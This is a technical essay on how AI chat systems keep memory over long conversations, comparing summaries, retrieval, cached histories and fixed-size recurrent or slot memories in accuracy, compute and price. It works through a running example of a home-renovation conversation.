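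Anthropic advises developers to write their own summary instructions when the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". This works for losses that a developer can foresee. A company that sells kitchens could tell the model to keep all measurements, but the developer of a general chat program can't list everything its users might ask about later.

When OpenAI's server compacts a conversation, it instead returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes earlier documentation that said compaction kept all user messages word for word and compressed only the model's replies and tool results. That rule would preserve the width of the stairs, because the woman typed it herself. But her messages would accumulate, so the memory would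 no longer have a fixed size. The current documentation says only that the compacted window can include some earlier items.

### What repeated summaries lose

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how much a summary loses. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, had it compress the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and asked about 20 of the facts. The model answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 60%.

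The true loss was probably larger, because 3,000 characters allow only 1.5 characters per fact, far too few to record 40% of the values, and 20 questions are a small sample. But the test is harsher than most conversations, because a summary can safely omit almost nothing from a list of unrelated numbers.

In a second experiment, closer to real use, Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project decisions, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3, through an 88-turn conversation. They summarized the conversation three times, adding more work between summaries. The model still had 91% of the decisions after the first summary, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. Total compression also rose from 9x to 31x, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated summarizing from the effect of having less space.

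The model gave no sign that anything was missing and kept working against the decisions it had lost. It had admitted the gap in what it knew about the drugs because each question named the missing fact. Nobody asks about a forgotten retry limit, so the model uses the normal value. If the woman asks about the back stairs, a model that has lost the 71 figure will probably ask her how wide they are. But if she asks it to choose a stove, it may recommend one that won't fit up the stairs.

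Frequent compaction creates more chances to lose a detail. At Belcak and colleagues' tightest setting for coding, which summarizes at 12,000 tokens, the renovation conversation would first be summarized at about turn 24. The width of the stairs would then have to survive at least a dozen summaries by turn 300.

### Text and vectors as memory

A written memory has two practical advantages over slots or a recurrent state. The woman can read the notes, see that the model has written 81 centimetres instead of 71, and correct the error. She can also give the same notes to a different model, whereas vectors work only with the model trained to use them. OpenAI's encrypted item has neither advantage. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the guide to a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes such built-in formats as specific to each provider.

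Filipek prefers vectors to written summaries because training can shape vectors directly. MemAgent partly answers this objection, since reinforcement learning can also shape what a model writes down. But that training signal is cruder, because it scores every version of the notes by whether a single answer is right, whereas a vector memory can be trained on the error in every token of a later reply.

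Written notes also contain only what the writer thought worth noting. If they record the quarrel with the electrician but leave out the stairs, they contain nothing about the 71. A vector can hold a little information about many things at once, some of which may prove useful.

### Searching the full record

Belcak and colleagues use coin tosses to show why notes of limited length can't be enough. An agent watches a long series of tosses and must later report any one of them. The results have no pattern, so a summary of limited length must eventually lose some. But if the program saves every message and lets the agent search them, the agent can look up the toss it needs.

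The same applies to the stairs. With a stored record, the system doesn't have to select details in advance. It can wait until turn 300 to choose, as it can with a large window. The record grows with every turn, but it is plain text on a disk, and the model reads only a small part of it.

*Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI* (Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam, 2026) describes one such system, CALMem. It saves each message and cuts it into overlapping pieces of at most 1,000 characters. A small embedding model turns each piece into a vector of 384 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the user writes a new message, the program compares its vector with all the stored ones and adds the closest pieces, up to five, to the prompt. CALMem can therefore return turns from the current conversation that compaction has removed. For the renovation up to turn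 300, the text and vectors would take about 2 MB, compared with 133 MB for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache.

An agent can also do the searching itself. Belcak and colleagues put long documents into files and let models search for words and read the surrounding lines. On AA-LCR, a set of questions about groups of documents with about 100,000 tokens in total, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65% with everything in its window and 84% with search. GPT 5.6 Sol improved only from 82% to 83%. On RULER, both models improved from below 66% to above 95%, but those texts had 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.5, with its 200,000-token window, couldn't have read them whole.

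### When the model doesn't know what to look for

Search works well when the question resembles the answer. CALMem's comparison has a good chance of matching "Will the stove fit up the back stairs?" with "the back stairs are 71 centimetres wide." If the woman asks "Which of these three stoves should I buy?", the closest pieces will probably be about stoves and kitchens. The model would have to infer that the stove must fit through the way into the house, then run a second search for stairs and doors. With the whole conversation in its window, it might at least use the width without searching for it, though long windows don't guarantee that either.

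Search can also fail on near-duplicates. In ordinary tests with up to 10,000 facts, Zahn and Chana found that search by embedding always led to the right answer. They then built groups of nearly identical documents that differed in a value, and the search put the right document first only 20% of the time, no better than guessing. A conversation about a renovation produces many sentences this similar, giving the widths of stairs, doors and gaps between cupboards.

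Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a "knowledge object" under an exact key, such as "back stairs, width", and looking it up by that key. In their tests, the lookup was always right and cost a small fraction of what it costs to put all the facts in the prompt. But a program has to recognize the fact and give it a key when the woman mentions it, so this method requires some of the selection that a full record avoids. The model also has to use the right key to retrieve the fact.

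Notes can help with that. Belcak and colleagues' summaries contain pointers to stored information as well as the information itself. A line such as "house measurements: turns 3, 41 and 87" takes only a few tokens, and it would remind a model recommending a stove to check the measurements. Whoever starts that line on turn 3 doesn't have to foresee the stove, only that someone may want the measurements again.

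## What a long conversation costs under each design

To answer the question about the stove on turn 300, a model with a large window works from 149,500 tokens of history, while a model with good notes works from about a page. As the conversation gets longer, the tokens submitted, the computation and the price grow at different rates, and a saved cache changes them by very different amounts.

### Counting tokens and comparisons

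Take a conversation of N turns with T tokens each. On turn k the model handles about kT tokens, including the new turn, so the total is

T + 2T + … + NT ≈ N²T / 2

For 300 turns of 500 tokens, this comes to 22.6 million tokens, although the conversation itself has only 150,000.

Attention compares tokens in pairs. Each token attends to itself and everything before it, so a text of L tokens has about L²/2 pairs. If the server discards its cache after every turn, turn k requires (kT)²/2 comparisons, and the whole conversation requires

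(T²/2) × (1² + 2² + … + N²) ≈ N³T² / 6

Jung and colleagues derive the same cubic growth when they argue for compressing conversations. If the server keeps the cache, it makes each comparison only once, and the conversation costs as much attention as reading it straight through:

(NT)² / 2 = N²T² / 2

In a slot memory, each token attends to the earlier tokens of its own turn and to S slots, so the total is

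N × (T²/2 + TS)

The table uses turns of 500 tokens and the 3,072 slots per layer that RxT-Beta reads.

| Design | Pairs after 300 turns | Pairs after 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, recomputed each turn | 1.1 trillion | 333 trillion |
| Whole history, cached | 11 billion | 500 billion |
| 3,072 slots | 0.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

Caching cuts attention work by a factor of about N/3, or about 100 at turn 300. The slots reduce it by another factor of 23. Reading a slot memory takes less work than reading a cache once the history has more tokens than the memory has slots, which happens here at turn 8.

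The last formula leaves out the computation needed to update the memory. Filipek estimates this at the order of S² per turn, because in the versions he prefers the slots also attend to one another. If all 3,072 slots did so, each update would take 9.4 million comparisons, over five times as many as the turn itself. The total after 300 turns would rise to about 3.3 billion, and the advantage over a cached history would shrink from 23 times to about three. The user doesn't wait for the update, but it still uses compute. The advantage grows again as the conversation continues, since each update takes the same amount of computation however long the conversation gets.

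### Saving a state between turns

Filipek compares what users pay by counting N²T tokens for both ordinary models and state space models, and NT for RxT. For ordinary models, this is a fair count of billed tokens, but it ignores the discount for cached ones. His separate comparison of computation does include a model with a persistent cache.

Filipek's criticism is harder to defend for state space models, because it assumes that such a model rereads the whole conversation on every turn to rebuild its state. A server can save the state at the end of turn 299 and load it at the start of turn 300, just as RxT's server must save its slots. The model would then process only the new tokens, so its total would also be N × T. RxT may use its memory better than a recurrent model does, but its total compute grows at the same rate.

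Filipek makes another slip, which weakens his own case. He calculates the compute needed to write a reply by adding the length of the history to the length of the reply. He should multiply them, because every token of the reply attends to the whole history. Long histories therefore take more compute than his table shows.

### When attention becomes the main expense

In addition to the attention computation, each token passes through the model's weights, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 140 billion operations per token, however long the conversation is.

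The attention work per token depends on the length L of the history. In a layer of width d, comparing the token with one earlier token takes about 2d operations across all the heads, and adding in that token's value takes another 2d. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of width 8,192:

4 × 80 × 8,192 × L ≈ 2.6 million × L

Attention and the weights take equal amounts of computation per new token when L is about 53,000 tokens, which the renovation conversation reaches at turn 107. Before that point, most of the computation for each new token doesn't depend on the length of the history. By turn 300, attention takes almost three times as much computation as the weights, so a new token takes 3.8 times as much as one at the start.

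The average over the conversation is lower because the early tokens had little to attend to. The table shows the total computation as a multiple of what the weights alone would need to process each token once. It assumes a model the size of Llama 2 70B throughout and excludes the computation for updating the slots.

| Design | After 300 turns | After 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, recomputed each turn | 291 | 7,240 |
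| Whole history, cached | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 3,072 slots | 1.06 | 1.06 |

So most of the waste that Filipek describes comes from discarding the cache. If the server keeps the cache, a 300-turn conversation with full attention takes a little over twice as much computation as one with slots. By turn 2,000 it takes about ten times as much, and the gap keeps widening.

With sparse attention, a conversation can run longer before attention needs more computation than the weights. Suppose the same model read only 2,048 selected tokens and found them with an indexer that needs a sixteenth of the multiplications, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attention would then need as much computation as the weights at around 820,000 tokens instead of 53,000. If the model also merged every four tokens into one entry, that point would rise to about 3.3 million. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash uses a quarter more computation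 per token at a million tokens than at 4,000. If the growth is linear, computation per token would double at a similar length, around four million tokens, or turn 8,000.

These figures count arithmetic operations, but memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model writes its reply. Llama 2 70B's weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits per number, as much as the cache of a 427,000-token conversation. With a single user, reading the weights therefore takes longer than reading the cache for most of the conversation. A busy server reads the weights once for all the users it is serving at that moment, but it has to read each user's cache separately. With 32 conversations at once, the caches together become larger than the weights when each conversation reaches about 13,000 tokens, or 27 turns. This helps explain why the models in Belcak and colleagues' tests gained so much speed from short contexts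 on fully loaded servers.

### The $1,800 conversation

Reactive AI illustrates the cost of rereading with Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that has a window of ten million tokens. The window holds 2,000 turns of 5,000 tokens. If the model rereads everything on every turn, it processes

2,000² × 5,000 / 2 = 10 billion tokens

The company found a price of $0.18 per million tokens at one provider. At that price, processing ten billion tokens costs $1,800, which the company compares to an average monthly salary in Poland. A model that processed each token once would handle ten million tokens, which would cost $1.80.

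The multiplication is correct, but the example applies the full price to every token, and providers now charge much less for text already in the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the usual rate for cached text as 10% of the normal input price, with 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists 2.5% for the newer model, or $0.20 per million cached tokens compared with $8 per million new ones. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists 10% for GPT-6 Astra and 5% for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

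The table applies current prices to Reactive AI's conversation. It covers input only, because the replies cost the same with or without a cache. DeepSeek's prices are off-peak, and the figures for the American models include the charge for writing new text to the cache.

| Model | Everything at full price | With cached history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $1,500 | $32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $6,600 | $227 |
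| Claude Fable 5.2 | $80,000 | $2,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $160,000 | $8,200 |

These costs are hypothetical, because none of these models has a ten-million-token window. Caching cuts the cost by 95% to 98%, and the cheapest model brings the total from a month's salary down to the price of a meal for two. But the cost still grows in the same way as the conversation gets longer. On V4.1-Flash, new tokens account for only $1.50 of the $32, and the rest pays for rereading earlier ones.

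A conversation that fits in today's context windows is far cheaper, because the cost grows with the square of the length. For 200 turns of 5,000 tokens each, a million tokens in total, the input would cost about $0.45 on V4.1-Flash and $30 on Fable 5.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra is expensive here partly because of a surcharge. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the price of all input, cached or not, doubles when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic's rate per token stays the same up to a million tokens. The surcharge is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which each token costs more to process as the history grows, but prices are an unreliable guide to costs. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount*, reported a cached price of about $0.0036 per million tokens in April. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* later listed $0.022 off-peak and twice that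 at busy times, for a model whose cache was no larger.

### What a pause costs

The discounts apply only while the cache exists. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes from its last use and costs 1.25 times the normal input price to write, while its one-hour cache costs twice the input price. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for a cache that lasts 30 minutes and 2.5 times for one that lasts 12 hours. People renovating houses take longer breaks than these caches last, so they lose the discount on the earlier conversation when they return.

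Suppose the woman's 300 turns fall into 60 sittings of five turns each, and she uses Claude Fable 5.2 with the five-minute cache. Within a sitting, she replies before the cache expires, but it always expires before the next sitting.

| Part of the input | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New messages and replies | 0.15 million | $10.00 | $1.50 |
| History read from the cache | 18.0 million | $0.20 | $3.60 |
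| History processed again after a break | 4.4 million | $10.00 | $44.25 |
| Total | 22.6 million | | $49.35 |

Nine tenths of the bill comes from the 59 times she returns after the cache has expired. If she had sent all 300 messages without a long break, the input would have cost about $6. For someone who talks to a model over months, a longer-lasting cache may therefore save more than a cheaper one.

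Providers pay to store the cache, though, and Google passes that cost on to customers. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it charges $0.75 per million new input tokens and $0.075 per million cached ones, plus $0.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Each read from the cache saves $0.675 per million tokens, which storage uses up in about 80 minutes. If the woman goes to bed, it is cheaper to delete the cache and process the history again in the morning. DeepSeek's caches are small enough to keep on disk, and it doesn't charge for storage.

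A saved recurrent state or set of slots would have a clear advantage here because it never grows, so a provider could afford to keep it for as long as the user has an account.

### When extracted facts become cheaper

Written notes avoid both the rereading and the expiry, but writing them costs money. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, measured when the notes save more than they cost to write and how much accuracy they lose.

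The memory system uses Mem0, an open-source program that turns conversations into short, separate facts. A small model, GPT-5-nano, extracts the facts from batches of ten messages, and the system stores an embedding of each one. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the 20 closest facts and gives them to GPT-5-mini to answer it. For comparison, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b answered the same questions with the whole conversation in their context windows. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, voting three times on each.

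The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of conversations. LoCoMo has ten dialogues of about 16,000 tokens each, with nearly 2,000 questions. PersonaMem v2 has conversations of about 23,000 tokens each and tests whether a model's answers fit the user's habits and preferences. LongMemEval has 500 conversations of about 102,000 tokens each.

| Test | Extracted facts | Whole history, GPT-5-mini | Whole history, gpt-oss-120b |
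|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| LongMemEval | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |

With the same model answering, relying on stored facts lowers scores by 33 to 35 percentage points on two of the tests and only seven on the third. Lasting preferences are easy to write down as facts, while dates and passing remarks often get lost. In one example, a user asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums. The system had stored an interest in "art-themed day trips" but no dates, and answered zero instead of seven. In another, it still listed the user's yoga classes as twice a week after a later message had changed this to three times.

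The low score of gpt-oss-120b on LongMemEval shows that a model can have the whole text and still fail to use it. The result for the facts also depends on the particular memory system tested, which gave the model only about 1,000 tokens of retrieved facts per question. The experiment doesn't separate facts that were never stored from facts that the search missed. A better memory system might score much higher at a similar price.

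The cost comparison assumes a finished conversation about which a user asks N questions. With the whole history, the first question pays the full price and the rest pay 10% for the cached text. With the facts, the user pays once for the extraction and then a small amount per question:

whole history = first question + (N − 1) × cached question

extracted facts = extraction + N × question

For an average LongMemEval conversation, the first question to the long-context model cost $0.0265 and each later one about $0.0036. Extracting facts from the conversation instead cost $0.0437, and each question after that cost $0.0013. Extraction was expensive because GPT-5-nano wrote about 83,000 tokens per conversation, presumably mostly reasoning, to produce some 200 facts.

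| Questions | Extracted facts | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

From the tenth question on, using the extracted facts costs less than rereading the text. At other text lengths, the break-even point is 13 questions for 30,000 tokens and nine for both 200,000 and 500,000. It stops falling because the costs of extraction and rereading both grow in proportion to the text's length.

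That break-even point depends heavily on the 10% rate for cached text. At 5%, with everything else in the study unchanged, it would rise from 10 questions to 20, and at the 2.5% that Anthropic charges for its Fable models, to about 50. Pauses lower it. If the cache expires before every question, each one costs the full $0.0265, and the facts are cheaper from the second question on. The woman with the renovation would be somewhere between a cache that never expires and one that expires before every question, probably closer to the second.

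The cheaper system is also less accurate, at 49% compared with 82% for the whole history. That drop is too large to call "modest", as Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit do. After 20 questions, using the facts has cost 26% less in total, but about 0.71 cents per correct answer, compared with 0.57 cents using the whole history. Using the facts doesn't become cheaper per correct answer until question 37. Both methods cost so little that, for many uses, a single mistake would matter more than the expense.

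The costs of both designs would change in a live conversation. The study put the entire history into memory before the first question, so it left out the cost of extracting new facts after each turn and the growth of the cached history.

### Fifty years of conversation

Someone who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with a model, or 60 turns of 500 tokens, fills a million-token window in 33 days. Over fifty years, they would exchange about 550 million tokens, which would take up a little over 2 GB as plain text at roughly four characters per token.

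V4.1-Flash's shared 4-bit caches reduce its KV cache to 890 bytes per token. At that rate, the cache for those fifty years would take about 490 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. At Llama 2's rate, it would have taken 180 TB. Storing the cache for a lifetime of conversation is therefore feasible, though storage isn't the only problem.

But the model also has to search that cache, and the search cost grows much faster. The table assumes the cached history is always available at $0.003 per million tokens, V4.1-Flash's off-peak price.

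| Length of conversation | Tokens | Cache | Total cost of rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 days | 1 million | 0.89 GB | $3 |
| 1 year | 11 million | 9.8 GB | $360 |
| 10 years | 110 million | 98 GB | $36,000 |
| 50 years | 548 million | 488 GB | $900,000 |

Processing the new tokens once would cost only $82 over the fifty years, at the same model's price for uncached input. By the end, rereading the conversation would cost $1.64 per turn, however short the user's message.

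Prices will probably keep falling, but the total cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. If cached tokens became ten times cheaper, the same money would pay for a conversation only 3.2 times as long. Prices would have to fall by a factor of 2,500 for the whole fifty years to cost $360.

For each new token, V4.1-Flash's four full searches would score 1.4 billion entries. The index keys alone would take up 93 GB, more than an H100 can hold, and the model would have to read them all again for every token of the reply. A cache also works only with the model that produced it, so the provider would have to process the person's whole history again from the text whenever it replaced the model.

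All of this assumes that a model could use 550 million tokens, but V4-Pro's retrieval already gets worse before one million.

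## How much a fixed-size memory can hold and what it loses

With a fixed-size memory, a model reads as many vectors on turn 300,000 as on turn 3, so the amount it rereads doesn't grow with the conversation. The tradeoff is that the memory can hold only a limited amount. Most conversations are far below that limit, and trained models use only a small part of their capacity.

### The counting argument

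A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens. A model that can reproduce any of them from memory needs a different state for each one, so Vⁿ can't be larger than 2^B:

n ≤ B / log₂V

An 8-bit memory has 256 states, just enough to give each two-token text from a 16-token vocabulary its own state. There are 4,096 three-token texts, so on average 16 of them share each state, and the model can reproduce at most one in 16. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Repeat After Me*. If the memory has B bits and the vocabulary has V tokens, the chance of copying a random text of L tokens without a mistake is at most 2^B / V^L. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a memory that has just enough states for every text of a given length, the chance of perfectly copying a random text one token longer is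 at most one in 50,000, although the model might still get nearly every token right.

### Zhou's theorem and its proof

Few users want their whole conversation repeated back to them. Zhou proves a similar limit for associative recall, which is closer to the question about the stairs. In Zhou's version, the model reads n key-value pairs scattered among filler tokens and must answer a question about one pair. According to the theorem, no model can combine three properties: fixed computation per token, a fixed-size state, and accurate recall of a number of facts that grows in proportion to the text.

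The proof starts from the size of the state. A state of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the values, and nothing the model computes from it later can add more. Next, Zhou uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to work out how much the model needs to know. To return a value correctly with probability 1 − ε, it needs at least (1 − ε) log₂V − 1 bits about that value. Finally, the values are random and independent, so knowing one doesn't help with another, and the requirements for all n pairs add up. This gives

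n ≤ B / ((1 − ε) log₂V − 1)

With a vocabulary of 65,536 and 90% accuracy, each pair takes up at least 13.4 bits. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula, so a fixed B means a fixed number of facts. (Zhou states the theorem for any accuracy better than guessing, but this formula works only for accuracies above 1 / log₂V. A tighter form of Fano's inequality covers the rest.)

The proof doesn't use the limit on computation. Even with a year of computation per token, a model would still have only B bits to answer from, so the conflict is between fixed size and growing recall. Zhou presents it as a three-way conflict because a model could keep a short summary and reread the full text whenever a question arrives. But that model's record of the text grows, so its state is fixed in size only if the record doesn't count as part of the state. Systems with written notes and search already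 use this workaround in practice by keeping the transcript outside the model.

### Zhou's recall experiments

Zhou also trained small two-layer models on associative recall. The table shows the largest number of pairs each could recall with at least 90% accuracy.

| Model | Text of 32 tokens | Text of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 10 (the most tested) | 16 |
| Gated linear attention | 9 | 4 |
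| Linear attention | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba | 1 | 1 |

In a separate test with four-layer models, replacing one Mamba layer with attention raised the number of pairs from 1 to 7, and replacing two raised it to 10.

All the fixed-size models stayed below 0.1% of the theoretical limit. The experiment couldn't have come close to testing the theorem, although Zhou takes this result as confirmation of it. The limit for most of these models was 18,724 pairs, but the vocabulary had only 32 tokens and every pair needed a different key. Gated linear attention also recalled fewer pairs from the longer text, although its state was the same size and had already held nine pairs. Evidently, the filler or the training limited its recall long before the size of its state did.

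### A worked example

Reactive AI gives enough detail about RxT-Beta to calculate its limit. On each turn, the model reads 3,072 slots of 512 numbers in each of 21 layers:

3,072 × 512 × 21 ≈ 33 million numbers

At 16 bits each, the memory's values take up 66 MB. The vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so it takes 16 bits to identify one. The memory could therefore hold at most 33 million random tokens, or 66,000 turns of 500 tokens each. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens and needs fewer bits, so the limit for a real conversation is higher.

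The same 66 MB would hold only about 74,000 tokens of cache at the 890 bytes per token listed for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a length the renovation conversation reaches at turn 148. Even this compact cache takes far more space than the text itself, since two bytes are enough to identify a token. The other 888 bytes go toward a representation that the model can search and use immediately. A fixed-size memory near its limit would have to pack the text so tightly that the model might not be able to use it, so 33 million tokens is only an upper bound.

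### Early tests of copying and recall

The first large comparisons, from 2024, showed that recurrent models failed well before their memory was full. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. Ordinary transformers, which use attention, needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn the task as Mamba, a recurrent model. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the best transformer could copy strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, while Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings not much longer than 50.

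The next test used models already trained on ordinary text. Each model received a phone book and had to find one person's number. With 70 or more names, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text, so perplexity again did not reveal the weakness.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, found the same contrast in models trained on identical data. With 1.3 billion parameters, a transformer averaged 47.6% on common-sense questions and Mamba 46.8%, but on a test of extracting details from documents, the transformer scored 73.2% and Mamba 12.9%. Within each type of model, a larger state almost always improved recall.

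These results are good reason for caution about recurrent models of that time, but they don't show whether the models failed because their memory was too small or because they used it badly. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy.

### 1,568 tokens in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a vector can hold if its contents are the best possible. They put one extra vector in front of a language model's input and left the model unchanged. For each text, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector held 1,568 tokens of a book at 99% accuracy. With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens.

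Random words were harder to store, with a maximum of 792 tokens for the larger model. The difference is much smaller when measured in information rather than tokens. The vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty about a book excerpt and 4,500 about random words. The model can already predict much of a book from its knowledge of English, so the vector only has to supply the rest.

This is encouraging for slot memories. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could hold *The Hobbit*, which has about 120,000 tokens. The renovation conversation up to turn 300 is only slightly longer, and RxT-Beta has 3,072 slots in every layer. But the researchers found their vectors through a slow search, run separately for each text, whereas a memory network has to write its vectors in one pass. They put the best lossless compression by trained encoders at about ten to one. They also tested only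 whether the model could recite the text from the beginning, which is a different skill from answering a question about one sentence in the middle.

### Numbers per fact

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts a trained recurrent state can hold. They found that Mamba models that had learned associative recall store key-value pairs somewhat like a hash table. The model turns each token into a short vector that looks random. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so a query for one key returns the right value plus a little noise from every other pair.

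Some of this noise cancels out. With n facts it grows like √n, so the state has to grow only in proportion to n to keep the answers clear. A larger vocabulary also calls for a larger state, because the noise then has more wrong tokens it could resemble. For a simplified Mamba model, the probability of a correct answer is about

p ≈ Φ(√(S / n) − √(2 ln V))

where S is the number of entries in the part of the state that stores values, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula gives 21 numbers per fact for 50% accuracy, 34 for 90% and 47 for 99%. Full Mamba models follow a curve of the same shape and need somewhat fewer numbers. Koren and colleagues also prove that any fixed-size state must grow at least in proportion to n × log V, so a cleverer update rule could improve the rate but not the form of the law. In a similar experiment, *Chain-of-Thought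 and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that gated linear attention needed a larger state to pass the same recall test each time the number of pairs went up.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found nearly the same rate by experiment. Their linear-attention models retrieved one pair for every 32 numbers in the state when the vocabulary was 8,192, and one for every 36 when it was 32,768. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference when the state stayed the same size.

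They predicted from this rate that a single layer the size of those in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They then trained such layers on texts with 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, retrieved 3,442, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. Both recalled hundreds of times as many pairs as any fixed-size model in Zhou's experiments.

The models still store much less than the counting argument allows. Each value in the smaller vocabulary carries 12 bits, so a state that needs 32 numbers per pair stores about 0.4 bits per number. If each number has 16 bits, that is 2% to 3% of the limit. The single vectors for Llama-3.2-1B stored about one bit per number, or 6%, even though gradient descent fitted each one to a single text.

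At one pair per 36 numbers, Kimi K3's recurrent state of 109 million numbers could hold about 3 million facts. RxT-Beta's active slots could hold about 900,000 if they stored facts as efficiently, but nobody has measured whether they do. Both figures are optimistic because a working chat model also needs its memory for things other than facts.

### Why models leave the room unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers did so well because they were trained only on recall. A fixed-size memory trained on ordinary text can do much worse. The researchers trained language models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, then had them continue a text that repeated an earlier passage word for word. When the passage was 2,048 tokens long, ordinary attention predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens correctly and DeltaNet predicted 56%. DeltaNet gets about half the tokens right without seeing the passage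 at all, so reading it barely helped.

After extra training on copying, the same DeltaNet model, with its state size unchanged, copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy. Further training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384 tokens. After the first round of training, DeltaNet's accuracy also fell more gradually with length than attention's. Attention was perfect up to 4,096 tokens but fell to 3% at 8,192, while DeltaNet was still at 62% at 16,384. However, the training made DeltaNet a much worse language model, as its accuracy on text it hadn't just read fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

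The original failure probably occurred because predicting ordinary text seldom requires exact recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same text. On the other 98.3%, the fixed-size models were about as good as attention, so training put little pressure on them to improve.

A milder treatment, which inserted repeats of earlier sentences into the training texts and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a longer context, worked better. A model with Kimi Delta Attention that was trained this way throughout extracted details from documents with 48.9% accuracy, close to the 52.1% of an ordinary transformer with standard training. Its perplexity on two language tests rose by 1.8 on average. The transformer also improves with this training, so the gap doesn't disappear, but a good part of it evidently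 comes from the training and not from the size of the state.

Gates can also make a layer lose information it needs. In a test of copying 4,096 random tokens, single DeltaNet layers got 90% right, while single Kimi Delta Attention layers got only 48%. Many of Kimi Delta Attention's separate gates never learned to stay almost fully closed, so they kept erasing what the layer had stored. The same gates make it the best of the four fixed-size designs at ordinary language, where forgetting is often useful.

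### Choosing before the question

Even a well-trained memory has to store things before anyone asks about them. Jelassi and colleagues tested the effect of this with two versions of a simple task. In the first, the model read a string, then received a few letters from it and had to say what came next. Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in its training. In the second, the few letters came before the string, and Mamba got everything right at every length tested, beating some of the transformers.

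The only change was whether the letters came before or after the string. When they come first, the model can look for them in the string, store what follows and ignore the rest. When they come last, any part of the string could be the answer, so the model has to store all of it. Zhou's proof depends on the same fact, because the model answers only one question but its state must hold enough information to answer any of the n.

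If the woman had mentioned the stove on turn 1, a memory would have needed only seven bits for the width of the stairs. Without that mention, the model has to guess what to keep from the kinds of detail that tend to matter later, and a measurement is more likely to matter than an insult from an electrician.

*Just read twice* (2024) connects this problem to a classic one in computer science, deciding whether two sets have a member in common. A model that reads the sets in sequence needs less memory if the smaller one comes first. The paper proposes repeating the text in the prompt, so that the model can use information from the first reading to select what to keep on the second. This helps recurrent models, but retrieving one number on turn 300 means rereading 150,000 tokens.

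### What the recurrent state of a hybrid keeps

Hybrid models have both a recurrent state and a KV cache, so researchers can use them to study what the recurrent state contributes. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, read a text, then deleted either the cache or the recurrent state and asked a question.

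With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up a value in a short dictionary or an item at a given position in a list. With only the recurrent state, they got none right, even when the lists were very short. The result was reversed for following instructions. Across the tests, the state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the models' ability to answer in the right language, while the cache alone preserved about 1%. For example, a model told to answer only in French replied "Bonjour!" to an English greeting when it had just its recurrent state. With just the cache, it replied "Hello!", although it could correctly name French as the language it was supposed to use.

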